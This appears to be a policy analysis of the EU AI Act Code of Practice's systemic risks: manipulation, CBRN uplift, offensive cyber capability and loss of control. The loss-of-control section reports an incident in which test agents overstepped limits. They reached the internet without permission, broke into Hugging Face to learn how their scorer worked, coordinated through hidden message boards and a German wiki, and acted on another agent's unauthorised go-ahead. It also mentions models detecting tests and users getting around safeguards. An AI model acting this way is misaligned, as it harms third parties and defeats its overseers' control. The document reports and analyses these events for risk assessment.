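The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The direct estimate of its effect on their results was a gain of only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

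AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false.

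In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid to hold a long conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do voluntarily.

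The study is strong evidence that current models can be more persuasive than experts in text, but weaker evidence of harmful manipulation, because the models weren't instructed to deceive anyone. The main results combine all six models, so they don't show how much persuasiveness grows with general capability.

A provider could adapt the method. For instance, it could test a version of its model instructed to mislead, if it told participants the truth afterwards. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, paying participants for 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost around £2,800. Sharing the data is harder. The UK institute withholds most transcripts because they often contain personal data and because someone could use those marked with persuasion results to train more persuasive models.

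These results also affect where companies can set their risk tiers. If Dommel's highest tier for manipulation were "more persuasive than expert humans", Merel would probably reach it before release. Dommel would then need a higher tier that Merel had not reached, perhaps based on how long the effects last or what happens after repeated conversations.

In March 2026, three months before the study appeared, the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios and how to forecast future capabilities at its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The signatories' obligation to write such scenarios had already applied for seven months, so the discussion suggests that they had not yet settled on a method.

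### Why many accounts name only three

Many descriptions of these rules mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but leave out manipulation, although the Code names all four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) both list all four.

The most likely explanation is that the other three risks were already more familiar than manipulation. Recital 110 refers directly to all three, but it mentions disinformation rather than manipulation. AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is among the most severe risks, as the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks show. Harm from manipulation is also harder to picture than a cyberattack that leaves a hospital without computers, because successful manipulation may look like an ordinary change of mind.

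It would be a mistake for signatories to omit harmful manipulation. A November 2025 version of one developer's framework lists it as a primary risk category alongside the other three. That version is hosted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

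## CBRN weapons risks

The Code of Practice defines CBRN risk as the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Because the definition includes accidents, it also covers a well-meaning laboratory that follows dangerous advice from a model.

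The Code doesn't define how much help is "significant". Providers have to decide that themselves, and most use the concept of uplift to do so.

### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook page about a disease gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. In the launch post for its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic similarly describes uplift as help that malicious actors couldn't have gotten from other sources.

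The result depends on which tools the comparison group can use in place of the model. If that group can use last year's chatbots, this year's model may seem to add little, and several small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no test shows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. The Code does not set a baseline.

Developers assess novices and trained groups separately because their chances of success without the model are very different. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 1% to 3%, and a trained team's chance from 50% to 75%. The novice's chance has tripled, but it has risen by only two percentage points, compared with 25 for the team. There are also far more novices than trained teams, but a trained team could probably do more damage, and a single average would hide all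 these differences.

Lone attackers and state programmes also require different defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis which found that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter.

### From uplift to tiers

Anthropic's two thresholds follow this division. The company applied them to Claude Mythos 5 in its *System Card* (June 2026). Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, and Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards for general use.

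| Threshold | What the model could do | Determination |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 has not reached it |
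| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) |

In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next version, Mythos 5.1, and again expressed some uncertainty about CB-2.

The Code requires tiers to be measurable, but none of these thresholds is a number; only the tests that inform them have numerical results. On a virology test with images, for example, Anthropic considers a score notable if it matches the expert average of 0.221, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. But a high test score doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through months of practical work. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, but it applies the safeguards anyway. OpenAI also applied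 safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and it fits the Code's requirement for a safety margin. It works less well at the top of the scale. No Anthropic model has yet reached the CB-2 tier, but Anthropic describes its decision on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models. If a later model crosses CB-2, Anthropic will need to define a higher tier.

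The thresholds in the table also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, but signatories of the Code must still assess the risks from these weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so the Code allows "proxy evaluations", in which testers use stand-in tasks instead of classified ones.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

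Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using such models, but no laboratory instructions beyond safety rules. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease and resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

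The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. The main result is weak evidence either way because it rests on only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

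They therefore pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and are unlikely to have helped them a lot.

Part of the reason may be that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND suggests that both bad advice and a lack of practical skill held people back. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

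That is a reason to expect a different result today, but a beginner with better advice might still fail to keep cells alive. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Anthropic's evidence on trained groups

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from plans that experts wrote using the model and other experts graded.

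In a defensive exercise, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

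Anthropic concludes that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the exercise is too small to show this. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders also guessed at the time saved.

Another exercise included a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for those with the model. In a biological exercise, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model made calculation errors, proposed overcomplicated designs and went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them. These weaknesses are a large part of why Anthropic placed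 the model below CB-2.

### Why both findings can be true

The novices in Boston and the experts in Anthropic's exercises needed different things from a model. A trained biologist can already grow cells, and is more likely to notice wrong advice and ask better questions. Similarly, Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says AI amplifies the expertise of organisations that already have laboratories and scientists, rather than removing the need for it. Her comments appear in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article based on a Guardian report.

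The models were also about a year apart, and the studies measured success differently. Hong and colleagues counted a task as done only when the cells or DNA passed a laboratory test. Anthropic's graders judged documents, and the company acknowledges that it couldn't check whether the biological designs would work. So a model may greatly improve an expert's plan but do very little to improve a beginner's laboratory work.

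Neither source measures the chance of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process as one project. Both sources mostly tested models with safeguards removed, so the results show what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. A provider that wants to estimate the real risk has to add its own assumptions about how many people would try, what else might stop them and how well the safeguards work.

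### Safeguards and how to show that they hold

The Code gives examples of acceptable safeguards and leaves the choice to the provider. Four of them matter most here:

- removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model learns less of it
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- running classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones
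- giving only vetted users access to the most sensitive capabilities

Anthropic uses several of these safeguards together. When Fable 5's classifiers detect advanced biology, Anthropic's apps pass the request to a weaker model. Approved researchers can apply to use Mythos 5 for beneficial work. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. It added the classifiers for advanced biology even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

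Anthropic says it deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers stricter than ideal, so they sometimes block harmless questions. One of the Code's recitals encourages more precise safeguards that preserve useful medical research, but acknowledges that these are harder to build.

A provider that relies on a safeguard must test it against people trying to defeat it, for instance by rewording requests or retraining the model. It must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already got around it and how likely it is to become less effective. The testing must be more thorough the more the decision to release the model depends on the safeguard.

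Dommel, the invented company, might find that its classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests to Merel. But a user who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would still get at least one answer 63% of the time. Dommel would also need to notice repeated attempts and close the account. It should therefore test a long series of attempts by one user as well as single requests.

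Even good safeguards leave some risk. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models. Classifiers and vetting do little once a developer has published a model's weights, because users can run the model on their own computers.

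The Act's duties for general-purpose models don't cover most specialised biology models. A model that generates only genetic sequences is probably not general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, however capable it is in its field. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised biology models to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

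### Is the risk speculative?

AI has not been shown to be decisive in any publicly known attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, and calls the danger serious but prospective.

The known cases are ambiguous. According to Digi24, Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which suspects used chatbots to look for information about a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some users got around Claude's restrictions after being blocked. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone don't prove bad intent.

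The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm, so no one has to wait for an attack before acting. This is a good reason to make companies test for uplift before release. The definition doesn't determine the results of those tests, though, and a company whose careful tests show little uplift should be able to rely on them.

Sceptics also argue that models only repeat public information. A trial can test this, since the internet-only group has access to the same information. The main result from Hong and colleagues is consistent with this view for novices using mid-2025 models. The argument is weaker for trained groups using newer models. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely went beyond published work, but they valued its ability to combine findings from different fields and apply them to a particular problem. That can save an expert weeks even if every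 fact is already public.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for practical laboratory skill offers less protection than some people think, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The Boston trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a larger share than Hong and colleagues had expected. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so inexperience was still a substantial barrier in 2025.

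## Offensive cyber capability

The Code of Practice, as published by the European Commission, defines cyber-offence risk as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN weapons, a model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The Code's examples include automating the search for software flaws and scaling up attacks. A model that helps a fraudster write one convincing email would probably not meet this definition.

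Providers have a separate duty to protect the model itself from theft and unauthorised access. A model that is fully secured against both could still help customers break into hospital computer systems.

### Measuring what a model can do

The simplest test is a single challenge in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sorts its challenges by difficulty, and no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

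A real attack takes dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten.

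AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. Its improvement over the earlier version could be chance, because two models that both succeed a little under half the time would differ by at least as much in about 26% of comparisons with ten attempts each. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial-systems range that no model had solved before, which is stronger evidence of progress.

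AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

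Such a trend can help with the forecasts the Code requires. Suppose Dommel, the invented company, has a model that can reliably do one-hour tasks, and its next risk tier begins at eight hours. Reaching eight hours takes three doublings, which would take 24 months at the older rate and 14 at the newer one.

The estimates are rough, however. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also capped how much text a model could process per task to keep results comparable over time, so the estimates understate what the models can do. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is now too easy to measure the newest models' limits.

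### A harder network

AISI built a tougher range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models received a goal but no hints.

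| Range | When AISI reported it (2026) | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
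| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but even that would be high for a network designed with no known way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI chief executive Henry de Zoete said the institute had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised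 its forecasts of cyber progress throughout 2026, but the models still outpaced them.

### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access to the network. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

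Zero Energy closes part of this gap because its computers have automated protection, but nobody watches for intruders or responds to them. In a real company, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice the median GPT-6.2 Astra run and disconnect the affected machines. The network also had no cloud services or real users. AISI had switched off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended.

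The result could also be an underestimate. AISI notes that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model might improve performance. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

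The test doesn't directly measure uplift either, because AISI did not compare people attacking a network with and without the model. But if a model can carry out the whole task from a one-line goal, a novice needs far less skill, and lack of skill is the kind of barrier the Code's definition is about. The novice would still have to get access to a model without safeguards, gain initial access to the network and avoid its defenders.

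A provider that relies on a range like this under the Code should explain in its Model Report how the range differs from real networks and whether each difference is likely to raise or lower the result. More realistic tests also carry risks. In an earlier evaluation, AISI gave models internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they acted against real people or organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

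### Two restricted releases

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The company first gave access to partners in critical industries, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Restricting a release does not by itself exempt a provider from the Act's duties, because the definition of placing a model on the market includes no minimum number of customers.

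OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI released the model but trained the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests and restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it again used stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

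Most of these steps have a counterpart in the Code:

| Step | Company | Closest part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Giving access only to vetted partners | Anthropic | Staged access (Measure 5.1) and restricted release (Measure 4.2) |
| Letting defenders use the model first | Anthropic | Offering others tools to reduce the risk (Measure 5.1) |
| Assigning the model to a capability level | OpenAI | Systemic risk tiers (Measure 4.1) |
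| Refusing advanced cyber requests | OpenAI | Changing the model's behaviour (Measure 5.1) |
| Vetting users who want more capability | OpenAI | Staged access (Measure 5.1) |

This match doesn't prove that either company complied. The Code also requires providers to test whether their safeguards withstand attack, and AISI's published Zero Energy results don't show whether they do, because AISI tested the models with those safeguards disabled. It's also unclear whether the Code prompted these decisions. OpenAI had already limited a security-focused version of GPT-5.5 to security professionals in May, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, three months before the Commission could enforce the rules.

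OpenAI's 2025 framework has only two tiers, High and Critical, but the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI therefore needs to add a higher cyber tier to the Framework it gives the AI Office, unless it has already done so.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, seemed to favour a stricter approach than the Code's. According to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, she said that a company that claims its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that such claims can also serve as marketing. The Code allows a company to release such a model if it judges its safeguards sufficient. If regulators treated every warning as a reason to ban a model, companies would have a motive to stop giving warnings.

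### What access European authorities had

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. It got access to Mythos after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Mythos 5 had been out for about three months. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra at most a few days after its release.

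The delay matters because ENISA could have used the time to look for flaws in European systems. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and the Code does not require a provider to let a public authority test a model before release. The AI Office has had the power to demand access only since August 2026. Its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, covered outside evaluations among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

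Britain has had earlier access to many models through voluntary agreements, but the agreements proved fragile. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cites a September letter in which AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1, so ENISA was testing an older version then. In October, a British minister said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

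### The same skill in defenders' hands

A bank can use a model to find the flaws in its software that a thief could find, and fix them first. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Offensive cyber capability differs in this respect from most CBRN capabilities, because a software fix can protect every user who installs it.

On 22 October 2026 the Commission detected an attack on its own systems that misused a publicly available AI tool, and it took several applications offline, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which is designed to find weaknesses in computer systems. The original download page disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies remained available. The Commission said in November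 that it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

ARTEX is a product built around AI, so the duties for systemic-risk models would fall on the provider of any such model inside it, and on ARTEX's maker only if the maker also provided such a model. The Code tells providers to consider the software that others might foreseeably build their models into, so a provider that tests only its own chatbot could miss this kind of misuse.

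Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly defenders can install fixes. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which would be hard for a hospital that can't easily switch off its equipment. Giving defenders access to a model first gives them a head start, but it may be short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's single challenges within weeks. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. Fakti.bg reports that AISI thinks open-weight models comparable to the Astra models may appear in 2027. Restricted access is therefore most useful if defenders spend the extra months fixing flaws, and if the vetted group includes the small firms and public bodies that are slowest to fix them.

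The Code lets providers take some of these benefits into account. It lists the balance between offence and defence as a factor in assessing risk, and its recital on precise safeguards applies to cybersecurity as well as medical research. A provider could, for instance, block requests to attack other people's networks but help vetted customers test their own.

However, the Code has no explicit step for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. Dommel estimated a 1–3% yearly chance of an attack on hospitals using Merel, with an expected loss of €2–15 million. If early access let the hospitals fix enough flaws to halve that chance, Dommel could use the lower expected loss of €1–7.5 million. If Merel also saved banks €50 million a year in security costs, Dommel probably couldn't subtract that from the hospitals' losses. The test in Measure 4.1 is whether the risk is acceptable, and the banks'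 savings don't make an attack on a hospital less likely or harmful.

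## Loss of control

The European Commission's Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen even if nobody involved wants to cause harm. The definition sets no minimum duration or amount of damage, so it could cover a model that fails to follow instructions for an afternoon as well as one that nobody can ever switch off.

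### What providers must examine

The Code says that the risk may come from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what people intend or value. It also mentions deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, self-replication, and models that create or improve other AI on their own. These are the entries in its list of risk sources that bear most directly on control:

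| Kind of source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Working autonomously, planning far ahead, recognising a test, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, automating AI research |
| Tendencies | Acting against human intent, disregarding the law, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, colluding with other models |
| Conditions of use | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems, little human oversight, contact with other AI systems |

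The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others". Under this definition, a model that scores lower whenever it detects a test is deceptive, and a tester doesn't have to prove that it meant to deceive anyone, which would be very hard.

### Why it is harder to test than misuse

Testers can assess the risk of a cyberattack by imitating the attacker, but loss of control has no outside attacker to imitate. Testers also need to know what the model tends to do without being asked, which they can't learn by telling it to cause as much harm as it can.

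Harmful behaviour may also be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Customers who run the model a million times a day would encounter it about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs would cost about $5 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on the Zero Energy range.

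Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Testers then have to make the test look like ordinary work, which is difficult for tasks as unusual as attacking a practice network.

The setting also affects the results. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during one cyber test and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A provider could use the lower rate to estimate the risk from customers' use of ChatGPT, but not the risk from its own tests without those protections.

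### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of one named risk, cyber offence, led to an incident involving another, loss of control. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

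The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving one another messages on an internal software service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide that the test need not stop |
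| 4–8 July | The service fails under heavy use and OpenAI rebuilds it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, starts stopping the tests, links the agents to the breach and discloses its involvement |

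Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data.

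Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

The investigators inferred the motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but also described their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

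Neither account suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and withdrew. Others expressed similar doubts and carried on, including one that resumed after another agent gave it a go-ahead that no human had authorised.

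The finding on motive is fairly strong for the week of the attack, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and excluded the events in May. They therefore could not confirm OpenAI's explanation that training had rewarded some forms of cheating and so may have encouraged the behaviour.

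### Were European systems affected?

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a letter to EU leaders from several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers. According to the summary, they wrote that AI systems had "attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents".

The clearest support for this comes from a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI agents occupied for two months in spring 2026. The agents made about 18,000 posts, using the wiki to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity, which no monitoring system had caught. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September and called it misalignment. It also sent the Commission an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

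In this case, agents misused a site serving German speakers, but this evidence does not support the stronger claim that they "attacked European IT systems". TNW reports that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI says that agents collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions, but it does not name the regions in its public summary. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic where incidents affected the EU, so it apparently did not have full information either.

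Public bodies have met the problem in their own tests as well, as AISI did when it gave models internet access.

### Does the Act reach models that nobody has released?

The Hugging Face breach began inside a company, during a test, and mostly involved a model that was never meant for customers. The relevant texts point in different directions:

| Text | What it provides | Effect on unreleased models |
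|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service | Excludes them, at least until first use |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from development, as well as from release and use | Suggests that some duties start earlier |
| Commission guidelines | A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and internal use that is essential to a service for others can count as placing it on the market | Includes some internal models |
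| Code of Practice | Signatories manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and continue development only if the risks are acceptable | Includes development, but only as a voluntary commitment |

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters argues for the narrow view that Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models on the market. The breach would then probably fall outside the reporting rules.

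Pistillo (2025) reads the Act more broadly in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. He argues that a company could place a model on the market by using it in its own business, since the Act's definition requires a commercial activity but not payment. The exception would be a model used only for scientific research. On this view, Article 2(8) covers only work done before any deployment. In the words of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, the Act "kicks in once an AI system is deployed, either internally or externally".

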